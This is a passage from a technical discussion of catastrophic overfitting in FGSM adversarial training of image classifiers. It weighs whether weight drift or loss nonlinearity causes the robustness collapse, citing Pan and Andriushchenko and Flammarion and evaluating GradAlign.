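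The remedy doesn't work well for plain FGSM training, where the result was 38.34%. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. This weakens the account of the original phenomenon, because Pan measured the flat paths on plain FGSM training, and the argument that the weights merely wander assumes that the drift has no such bias. If there is a bias, something is pushing the weights towards collapse, possibly the lower FGSM loss available from a downward bend.

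### Cause, symptom or end state

Pan describes gradient masking as the end state of the collapse. Afterwards, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while ten steps defeated the network, so even a short multi-step attack had stopped working. But linearity starts to break down earlier. Pan found that the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before robustness collapsed. PertAlign also fell before the collapse. We would expect this order if nonlinearity causes the collapse, but a drift in the weights could also produce the nonlinearity first and the collapse later.

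There is a stronger argument that nonlinearity is necessary for the collapse. FGSM always reaches a loss within 2γ of the highest in the budget, where γ is the linearisation error, so if PGD reaches a loss higher than FGSM's by D, γ must be at least D/2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw such a gap open at the collapse. So the weights can't drift to a point where FGSM badly underestimates the adversarial loss unless the loss becomes nonlinear in the input. Pan's account may explain why training doesn't reverse the drift, but the drift doesn't show up in the training loss because of the nonlinearity.

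The interventions support the same conclusion, except for GradAlign's failure on PathMNIST. Even a successful weight reset probably restores linearity, since the cosine between the two attack directions stayed at 0.75–0.83 for the averaged weights in Pan's FGSM run.

This supports a narrower version of the curvature view, in which low curvature matters because it keeps the attack accurate. GradAlign doesn't penalise large gradients, so a steep linear loss would satisfy it perfectly. The robustness has to come from training on the FGSM examples, which penalises a steep loss as long as FGSM finds the right perturbation. How low the curvature has to be depends on the attack and the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training also collapses on CIFAR-10, but only at larger budgets than FGSM training does, and that adding GradAlign prevents this collapse too.
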